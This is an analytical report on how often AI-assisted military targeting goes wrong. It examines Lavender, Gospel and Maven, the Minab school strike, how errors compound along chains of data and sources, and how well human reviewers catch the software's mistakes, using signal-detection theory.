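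The lecture was before the war, so it can't show how officers used the software after October 2023. The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly cites its directives while the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent examination even if some of its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia, who had been sceptical of the early reports on the Gospel, writes that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. She adds that nobody can fully verify it unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

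Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, describe their documentary, which is based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. This makes it less likely that the 2024 account rested on a few people with a grievance. But Abraham worked on both, and some of the film's testimony had already appeared in the earlier articles, so the film does not independently confirm the 90% check.

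It is also unclear how many people on the list Israel attacked. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war and added tens of thousands of people to its tracking systems some weeks after that, which contradicts the first account. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's count of 15,000 targets attacked by November 10, 2023. That total includes buildings and tunnels, so by then Israel could have attacked well under half of the 37,000 people on the list as separate targets. The figure of 3,700 is therefore an estimate of wrong names on the list, and the number of those people who died because they were listed could be much lower. The figure also excludes their relatives and neighbours, who often died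 in the same attacks.

### The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Neither the IDF nor its critics appear to have published a comparable figure for the Gospel, which recommends buildings. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch cites, the Gospel's targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that Israel attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. The IDF says it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives.

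An accuracy figure for the Gospel might not mean much even if the IDF released one, because it would depend on which standard the testers used. With power targets, for example, software that finds a tall building of the kind its users want is correct by their standard, but by the legal standard the recommendation is wrong unless the building is also a military objective.

Even when Where's Daddy?, the phone-tracking tool, is following the right man, it can get the time or place wrong. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone's location is not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular building, partly because people in a war lose, share and replace their phones. Locating a phone from nearby cell towers is especially imprecise, and Israel's attacks had badly damaged Gaza's telephone network.

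*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers in the documentary said the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's hacked phone, were enough to trigger an air strike. The phrase is fairly good evidence that a father has come home, but no evidence that he is a militant. Abraham and Szor write that "in many cases" the target turned out not to have been in the house, but they give no number. An attack on a house where the target is absent kills only other people, and it isn't counted as a mistake in the 90% figure for Lavender if the name was right.

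### Image recognition outside the test conditions

Software that recognises missiles or vehicles is easier to test, because testers can usually find out what a picture shows. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force program, in a test that Military Times dates to 2021. The program performed well under ideal conditions, when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own stated confidence was 90%.

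Software is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the items it rates at 90% are correct. An officer who trusted this program's rating would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, but about three in four were. Low accuracy is less dangerous if the software also reports low confidence, because the officer then knows to check.

The 25% figure should not serve as an estimate for systems in the field. It is one general's rough summary of one experiment, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so he couldn't have known which change hurt performance most. Military Times says the test took place "in real conditions", which seems to be a misreading. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021, but the cause of the failure is harder to fix. The engineer and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings explains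 that software becomes brittle when its training data contain too much of one kind of image and too little of others. An air force can't easily photograph another country's missiles from every angle, the way developers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians.

Maven has had similar trouble. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the program, repeats her finding that the models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models had difficulty with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) states that dense foliage and decoys also cause difficulty, and that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts like western Iraq's, where the weather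 can change the landscape abruptly.

Airwars gives no source for the desert figure, and it is odd that the models would do so badly in a desert when they did comparatively well on Afghanistan's dusty ground. The most likely explanation is that models do worse wherever the scene differs from their training images, and that no landscape is hard in itself. If so, a single accuracy figure for Maven would be of little use to a commander, who needs to know how well it works in the place and season of the next operation.

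It is also unclear what "success rate" and "accuracy" mean in these reports. Suppose a set of images contains 100 enemy vehicles. Software that finds 30 of them and marks nothing else has a recall of 30% and a precision of 100%. Software that finds all 100 but also marks 233 tractors and rocks has a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%. Someone could describe both as 30% successful, but the first would miss most of the enemy vehicles, while the second would recommend attacks on farmers' tractors.

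Maven has changed so much that these scores are now mainly of historical interest. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's reporting that the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also reports that people are becoming less able to check the results. Even if the newer software halved the share of errors, processing five times as many targets would still produce two and a half times as many wrong ones. The current system doesn't seem to have a public accuracy figure. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that the American government won't tell the public what its main AI systems do or whether they work.

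### Tests of planning software, and bad translations

The US Air Force has released more about its tests of AI for planning strikes. In a 2025 exercise called DASH-2, participants had to match a set of aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that officials were enthusiastic about the results of the test series, even though the software could still propose bad or nonsensical options.

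Because the exercise supplied the targets, it did not test whether software can tell a lawful target from a protected one. A plan that sends the wrong aircraft to a missile battery may waste a mission or endanger the crew, but it doesn't make a school a target. The results still matter for review. Assuming, for illustration, that a staff officer needs five minutes to check each plan, ten plans would take 50 minutes to check, three times as long as the human team took to write its three plans.

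Militaries also use language software to process the intelligence behind a recommendation, where errors bear more directly on whom to attack. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), found that Israel's military uses commercial AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and cross-checks the results with its own targeting systems. An intelligence officer told the reporters about targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. But listening to the original audio or seeing a translated transcript takes an extra step, which analysts may skip under time pressure.

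This is one officer's account, and it doesn't include the number of mistakes or the number of translations. The Associated Press didn't tie the mistakes to a particular product, though it noted that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, sometimes makes up text that nobody said. Microsoft, which supplies the Israeli military with cloud and AI services, later said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that AI tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and gave no figure to support this.

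### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that month that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. A strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

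The case appeared to be the first in which a military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked about it, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in targeting. The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If the records can't show whether the strike was among those 85, finding no indication of AI in them is weak evidence that none was used.

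Even a clear answer would not make this a case of a wrong recommendation. If the car was a lawful target, the software or person that chose it was right, and the error was failing to notice or account for the man beside it. Airwars also mentions reports that the same wave of strikes killed up to five medical workers from an Iraqi militia force and damaged a field hospital. If the attackers had chosen the hospital as a target, that would be a wrong recommendation in the strict sense, because the law protects medical workers and facilities even when they belong to an armed force.

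Researchers at Airwars have examined hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, including many of the more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022. Investigators mainly judged whether reports of civilian deaths were credible. They had not looked into the technology behind the choice of target in any of the assessments Airwars had examined so far, so these assessments can't show whether software caused a mistake.

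### Why nobody can calculate a field error rate

To calculate how often AI recommendations that led to attacks were wrong, someone would need to know how many attacks followed such a recommendation and how many of those hit a person or object that the law protects. The public figures for Gaza and Iran combine all strikes, without separating targets that software proposed from those that analysts had found on their own, perhaps years earlier.

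The error rate of AI-assisted attacks cannot be calculated if nobody records which attacks involved AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that a force carries out 1,000 attacks and investigators later confirm that ten hit the wrong target. If AI contributed to all 1,000, the error rate of the AI-assisted attacks was 1%. If it contributed to only 100, the rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the ten mistakes were among them, to 10%, if all ten were.

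The count of mistakes is usually incomplete too. Confirming a mistake requires a witness or other evidence, an investigator who can reach it, and a decision about who the victim was. An investigator who classifies a dead man as a militant because software gave him a high score is only repeating the software's judgment. If investigators in the example found only one mistake in five, there would have been 50, and up to 50% of the 100 AI-assisted attacks could have been mistakes.

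Armed forces should be able to record their use of AI. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs parts of Maven, uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. An armed force could require each strike file to carry that disclosure from the first detection to the damage assessment. However, according to a report obtained by The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon has cut the staff of its main centre for preventing civilian casualties and scrapped a database of civilian harm records, while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

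## How do errors build up along a chain of data, models and people?

An accuracy figure for targeting software covers only one step in the chain that leads to an attack. People collect and label the data before the software runs, sometimes years in advance, and other people check its recommendations afterwards. A mistake can enter at any step, and later steps can catch it or pass it on. How many mistakes get through depends on how often each step fails, and even more on whether the steps fail for the same reasons.

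### Facts that must all be true

Suppose the case for attacking the imaginary warehouse rests on one intercepted phone call about rockets. The recommendation is right only if the translation is accurate, the caller knows what he is talking about, he means this warehouse and not another one, and the rockets are still there. If each of these four facts is 97% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 88.5%. An analyst who considered the facts one at a time would find nothing to worry about, but more than one in nine such recommendations would be wrong.

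The more facts a decision depends on, the less likely they are all to be true. If ten facts are each 97% certain, all ten hold only 74% of the time. To be 95% sure of four facts together, an analyst needs to be about 98.7% sure of each. Extra care helps most when it goes to the least certain fact. If three facts are 99% certain and the fourth is 80% certain, the chance that all four hold is 78%. Making the first three completely certain would raise that chance to only 80%, while making the fourth 99% certain would raise it to 96%.

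The four facts may not be independent, but that makes little difference here. All four would hold 88% of the time if the mistakes never coincided, and 97% of the time if they always did.

A program's confidence score can leave out errors in the data it relies on. Suppose a program reports 95% confidence that a building belongs to a military base, and assumes that all its records are current. If 10% of the records are out of date, and an outdated record always means that the building is now civilian, the real probability is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The program could be perfectly calibrated in tests with current records and still be overconfident in the field.

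### Corroboration, and sources that copy each other

A second source can make a fact more certain. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 1,000 buildings in a town are lawful targets, a base rate of 5%. Informants name 45 of the 50 lawful targets (90%) and 95 of the 950 protected buildings (10%). Being named therefore multiplies the odds that a building is a lawful target by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19, which is a probability of 32%.

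If drone footage has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the informants' mistakes, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 lawful targets that the informants named and about 10 of the 95 protected buildings. The odds rise ninefold again, to 81 to 19, so a building that both sources name has an 81% probability of being a lawful target. A third such source would raise this to 97%.

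But the person watching the footage may have already read the informants' report and may see what it led him to expect. In that case, all 140 buildings pass the second check, and the probability stays at 32%. An officer who believed the sources were independent would expect 19% of these buildings to be wrong, when in fact 68% would be. Partial copying is probably more common. If the viewer repeats the informants' judgment half the time and judges independently the other half, the probability is 45% when the two sources agree.

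A source that disagrees counts as much as one that agrees. If the informants and the footage both point to a building but a third source of the same quality disagrees, the odds fall by a factor of nine and the probability drops from 81% back to 32%. A target file that leaves out the dissenting source will therefore look much stronger than it should.

Software makes it harder to notice when one source has copied another, because it brings so much onto one screen. The number of data feeds in a system such as Maven is a poor guide to how many independent sources it has. An analyst might see a satellite picture captioned "naval base", a database entry for a naval base and a recommendation to attack the naval base. If the caption and the recommendation both come from the database entry, the analyst has one source, not three. An analyst can test each source by asking how it would have picked up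 the change if the navy had moved out last year.

### One cause, many errors

Copying is most dangerous when a whole list depends on the same flawed source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes one such source, a database called MIDB that American target developers rely on. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

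A record becomes less reliable with each year it goes without an update, just as a conclusion becomes less reliable with each uncertain fact it depends on. Suppose that 1% of military sites pass into civilian use every year, a rate invented for illustration. After ten years, about 90.4% of the sites (0.99 to the power of 10) would still be military. Of 1,000 entries that nobody has updated in that time, about 96 would describe places that are now civilian. After 20 years, about 182 would.

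Suppose also that the 1,000 ten-year-old entries go through six checks, each of which would catch half of the 96 wrong entries on its own. If the checks are independent, only one or two wrong entries get through all six. If all six consist of looking the site up in the same database, they catch and miss the same entries, so 48 get through, and a seventh check of the same kind would not catch any of them.

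Training data can also be a shared cause of errors. If the training images contain few tanks in snow, the software will tend to miss tanks in snow everywhere, all winter. A loose definition can have the same effect. Lavender's training used "Hamas operative" loosely, which would make the software wrong about nearly all the civil defence workers it flags, even if its average error rate were low. If these workers made up 2% of a list, they would add only about two percentage points to its error share, and a commander who saw only the average would not know that one group of civilians faced a far higher risk than the others.

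One advantage of a shared cause is that a single repair can remove many errors. Another is that finding one error can help locate others. If a school turns up on a target list because its entry is ten years old, every other entry of that age should be rechecked before the next attack.

### When strikes feed the next list

Records of who died in attacks can become evidence about how good the target list was. Suppose a force kills 1,000 people from a list with an error share of 10%, and records all of them as militants because they were on the list. If the force then tests the list against those records, it will find no errors. If investigators look properly into one death in five and get each of those right, they will find 20 of the 100 mistakes, and the list will seem to be 2% wrong. Either result might persuade a commander to lower the approval threshold.

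The record can also enter the training data. A system like Lavender starts from a group of confirmed militants and looks for people who resemble them. If its operators added the 1,000 dead to that group, 100 of the new examples would be civilians. This would do limited harm if those civilians had nothing in common, because their features would mostly blur the pattern. It would do more harm if many of them were, say, ministry drivers, because the software would then rate other ministry drivers as more likely to be militants. The next round of attacks would kill more of these drivers, and the record would list them as militants too.

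No armed force appears to have disclosed whether the people it kills enter its training data, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers, but that reflects a bad initial definition of a militant and does not show that strikes fed back into the software. An armed force can prevent this feedback by using evidence other than the target list to establish who the dead were, and by recording people as unknown until it has investigated them.

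### How a school stayed on the target list

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an American attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. By late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Most public information about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. They agree on the outline but less on the details.

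The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an armed force separate from Iran's regular military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, according to CNN reporting summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, dates the wall between them to 2015 and the separate entrances to the following months. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg investigation, mentions a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

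The school still had some links to the base. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the Associated Press found that it lay within the same outer wall, and some of the pupils were children of officers who worked there. The children were civilians whatever their parents did, but software that looks for connections between people and places might have found officers' phones at the school gate every morning and treated this as support for the old label. Nobody has reported that this happened, but the possibility shows why movement data is a poor check on such a site.

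American records still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the target database, in which every entry has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the staff responsible for this entry probably worked at either the DIA or the intelligence section of CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, and that the volume of data could have overwhelmed them. People reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the entry.

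In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The people who later planned the strike never saw the note. Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, and The Decoder's headline gives the same account, but the article under that headline and Torpey's article mention only changes at the site. A remark about new walls would have been a reason to check the site again, while identifying it as a school should have been enough to take it off the list. Either way, the target file lacked a dissenting source of the kind that can cut a probability from 81% to 32%.

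The Pentagon's no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals and schools, should have offered another chance to catch the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre then stopped its work on updating the list.

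Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. The warnings reportedly appeared inside the platform staff use to develop targets. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The people who spoke to the Post thought that older targets might not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

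### What Maven's users expected

Staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected the software to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear.

A check that people wrongly believe exists can be worse than no check. Suppose an officer knows that 10% of old entries are out of date and believes that the software flags 80% of those. When an entry comes through without a flag, the officer will put the chance that it is out of date at about 2%. If the software doesn't look for outdated entries, the chance is still 10%, and the officer may skip a phone call or a fresh satellite image that would have seemed necessary at that level of risk.

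CNN's account is slightly at odds with Bloomberg's, because in one officers ignored warnings and in the other staff waited for warnings that never came. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development platform and the staff who waited for them worked mainly in Maven, or if the accounts concern different people at different stages. Only the inquiry's full text could settle this. The answer matters for deciding who is to blame, since ignoring a warning is worse than never receiving one.

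Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That is probably a fair description of the contracts. Palantir therefore did not see finding outdated records as its job, but some users thought the software was doing it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence.

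### The first day

Speed and staff cuts made late discovery of an error less likely. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional confirmations. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some of that time had presumably gone to clerical work that was worth eliminating, but it had also let people look at each site.

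Torpey reports that the number of Pentagon staff working to prevent civilian harm had fallen by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and that CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. If a review takes half an hour, an assumption for illustration, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, which is a little over a week for ten people and three months for one. The old team could not have reviewed every target on the day of the opening attack, but planning took months, which would have been long enough. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would still have had to look beyond the target database, for instance at Google Maps.

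Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a normal school day in Iran. Staff at the school telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The governor of the province put it at about 10:45, but a father who survived told the Post that he arrived at around 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the missile hit.

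Bryant told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that staff commonly start from outdated imagery, but are supposed to check it against other intelligence and study the target and the civilians around it as close to the time of attack as possible. A fresh look might well have shown hundreds of children at the building. The people who chose the target apparently did not look again, or did not recognise what they saw.

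Assessment after the attack could have led to corrections earlier in the chain. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. These stages deal with basic questions, including whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. If the school building was the intended target, the answer was yes, so an assessment that went no further would have counted the attack as a success. In the third stage, analysts review all the available intelligence. Commanders almost always order this stage soon after a noteworthy strike, but as of early July they had not done so here. One source said it could not run alongside the independent inquiry that the military started in March.

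CENTCOM also let only a few officers see the interviews from that inquiry, CNN's sources said, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information. The restriction made those commanders less likely to learn of any other old entries with the same fault.

### How many people died

Airwars spent months checking names and has identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults. The adults included 26 staff and five parents who had presumably come to collect their children. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people died and 95 to 111 were injured. The Associated Press, which reported these figures, could not establish how many missiles hit the school.

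Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and seven parents, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 178 dead in Minab and in a second strike, on a sports complex in Lamerd. Lamerd accounted for 22 of those deaths, which leaves at least 156 at the Minab school.

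Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths by the next day and 168 soon afterwards, although the Post's March article attributes a toll of at least 175 to them. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also gave a total of 168 in March, counting pupils, teachers and others (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). The New Arab attributes to state media a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, probably mistaking the total for the number of children. The firm minimum is 157, the number of victims who have been named, and the true figure is unlikely to be much above 168.

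### Officials, the inquiry and the UN mission

The accounts of the ignored warnings and the skipped checks come from anonymous officials, who had access to information that outsiders lack. Some of them may have wanted to shift blame to another agency or to a contractor. The accounts largely agree on the main point, that the target data was out of date, but they agree less on what the data showed. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

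The Pentagon's inquiry is known only through leaks. In March, two officials told The Intercept of a preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school through a "targeting error", after mistaking it for part of the neighbouring base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report from the same month that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. In September, officials involved in the inquiry described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Nobody outside the government can check how much weight the written report gives each failure, or whether the final version will keep all three.

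Officials have been vaguer. President Trump said in March that Iran itself had probably hit the school. The investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. In May its head, Admiral Cooper, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior Pentagon officials planned not to publish the findings until after the November midterm elections.

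The UN mission reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article from the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the report at length, reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact and that two missiles hit it a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the second killed many children who had moved to the upper one. This rules out a stray missile but does not contradict the leaked finding of a targeting error, because attackers can hit the building they aimed at and still have chosen it by mistake.

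*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynetnews, reports that the mission went further than the leaks and found more than negligence. The mission concluded that American forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It also concluded that they had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, someone had added a newer, equally unreliable source to the old data.

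The evidence for recklessness is harder to judge than the evidence for the strike itself. The mission interviewed 73 witnesses for a report that also covers Iran's killing of protesters. Its chair, Sara Hossain, said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that it had no access to the country, and according to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times without a reply. It therefore had to infer what American officers knew. CNN's account of ignored warnings would support an inference of recklessness, but the 2019 note would not if it is true that nobody involved in planning the strike had seen it. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

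### Was it human error?

Several people with military experience have argued that the strike was a human failure, or at least warned against blaming AI. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a war with Iran, and that it would be surprising if this site had not already been on a list. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

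Much of the chain supports this view. People failed to update the database, and separate systems kept the 2019 note out of sight, an organisational failure unrelated to AI. If CNN's sources are right, officers saw warnings and overrode them. Political leaders cut the civilian-harm teams and demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Maven took in a false label that was already years old, and a paper list with the same label would also have included the school.

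Petraeus's point about the final decision, however, is little help in judging the role of software. A person formally decides in every decision-support system, and if that made an error purely human, no such system could ever contribute to one. A better test is whether the school would probably have survived if the staff had worked without Maven.

The evidence on that test is mixed. Without Maven, the site would still have been in the database, and a hurried staff might have chosen it anyway. But staff who had spent hours on the list would have had more opportunity to check it, and more reason to if they did not expect software to catch outdated records. The officials involved in the inquiry evidently thought this mattered, since they included reliance on Maven among the three failures. In public accounts, they did not say how likely a slower process would have been to catch the mistake.

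Maven probably did not create the error, but it made the error more convincing. Staff put in an old label and got back a ranked recommendation, which could look like a second opinion on what the building was, although it relied on the same label. The software handled the site correctly given the records it had, so an ordinary accuracy test that used the database as its answer key would have marked the school as a correct recommendation.

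## How many wrong recommendations do human reviewers catch?

In experiments on other tasks, people have caught between about a fifth and about nine-tenths of an AI system's errors. These experiments, mostly with medical images, faces and pictures of aircraft, are the best evidence there is, because no armed force seems to have published a figure for its own target reviewers. Reviewers do better when they have evidence of their own. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that misled the software will probably be misled too, as apparently happened with the school in Minab.

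### The reviewer as a second detector

The software is meant to tell lawful targets from everything else, and the reviewer then tries to tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Signal-detection theory provides ways to measure how well someone does such a task. Green and Swets's 1966 book is the classic account, and Macmillan and Creelman's 2005 guide is a standard reference.

A reviewer can approve a recommendation that is right or one that is wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation catches the error, but rejecting a right one gives up a lawful target.

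The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer an impression of how strong the evidence is. Right recommendations make a stronger impression on average, but their impressions overlap with those of wrong ones because some rocket stores look like ordinary warehouses and some warehouses look like rocket stores. The reviewer approves a file if its impression is above the approval threshold. The sensitivity index, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations.

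A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 who saw one right and one wrong file side by side would pick the right one 76% of the time. That would rise to 92% with a d′ of 2 and 98% with a d′ of 3.

Researchers calculate d′ from the two approval rates:

d′ = z(correct approvals) − z(wrong approvals)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A reviewer who approves 95% of the right recommendations and 74% of the wrong ones has a d′ of 1.64 − 0.64, or 1.

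Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The table shows how many remain after review if the reviewer approves 95% of the correct ones, and how many remain if a stricter threshold reduces that share to 80%.

| d′ | Wrong approvals, 95% of right ones approved | Error share after review | Wrong approvals, 80% of right ones approved | Error share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
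| 0 | 95 | 10% | 80 | 10% |
| 1 | 74 | 8% | 44 | 6% |
| 2 | 36 | 4% | 12 | 2% |
| 3 | 9 | 1% | 2 | 0.2% |

With a d′ of 1 and the looser threshold, the reviewer catches 26 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 correct ones, so the error share falls only from 10% to 8%. A commander who knew that a person had checked every file might expect a much larger drop.

The stricter threshold leaves fewer wrong targets on the list, but the reviewer then rejects 180 lawful targets instead of 45. Some of those may be rocket launchers that keep firing, although a rejected file can go back to analysts for more evidence. Strictness is a poor substitute for skill, because a reviewer with a d′ of 1 would have to reject about 94% of the lawful targets to bring the error share down to 1%.

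### Where a sensible reviewer would set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common wrong recommendations are and how bad it is to approve one. In signal-detection theory, the reviewer should approve a file only if its evidence favours "right" over "wrong" by more than this ratio:

(share wrong ÷ share right) × (cost of a wrong approval ÷ cost of rejecting a right recommendation)

If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers approving a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one equally bad does best by approving 98% of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones. If only ten of the 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer does best by approving nine of them. But if approving a wrong recommendation is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one, a figure chosen only for illustration, and 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer should approve about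 8 of the wrong ones and reject about 250 of the 900 right ones.

This is why a reviewer can look careful when judged by how often they are right, but reckless given the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, defines over-reliance as a threshold for accepting the AI's recommendations that is too lenient for the stakes. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will set a lenient threshold.

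Here d′ should measure how well the reviewer spots the software's own mistakes, which is usually harder than telling fighters from civilians in general. The software has already discarded the civilians who look nothing like fighters, leaving those whose phones and movements look suspicious. If the reviewer looks at the same phone records, d′ may be close to zero. The check on sex that officers described in Gaza can't separate fighters from civilians among the men on a list, so its d′ for them is exactly zero.

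### Rare errors are easy to miss

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

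A targeting reviewer has to find the wrong recommendations, and at one in ten, as in the illustration, they are rare enough to be easy to miss. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the items they are searching for when those items appear in a tenth of the images or fewer.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare had no reliable effect on people's sensitivity, but it raised the threshold of evidence they needed before reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. A reviewer who behaved the same way would need stronger signs of a mistake before rejecting a file. Smaller experiments reported larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the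 average somewhat.

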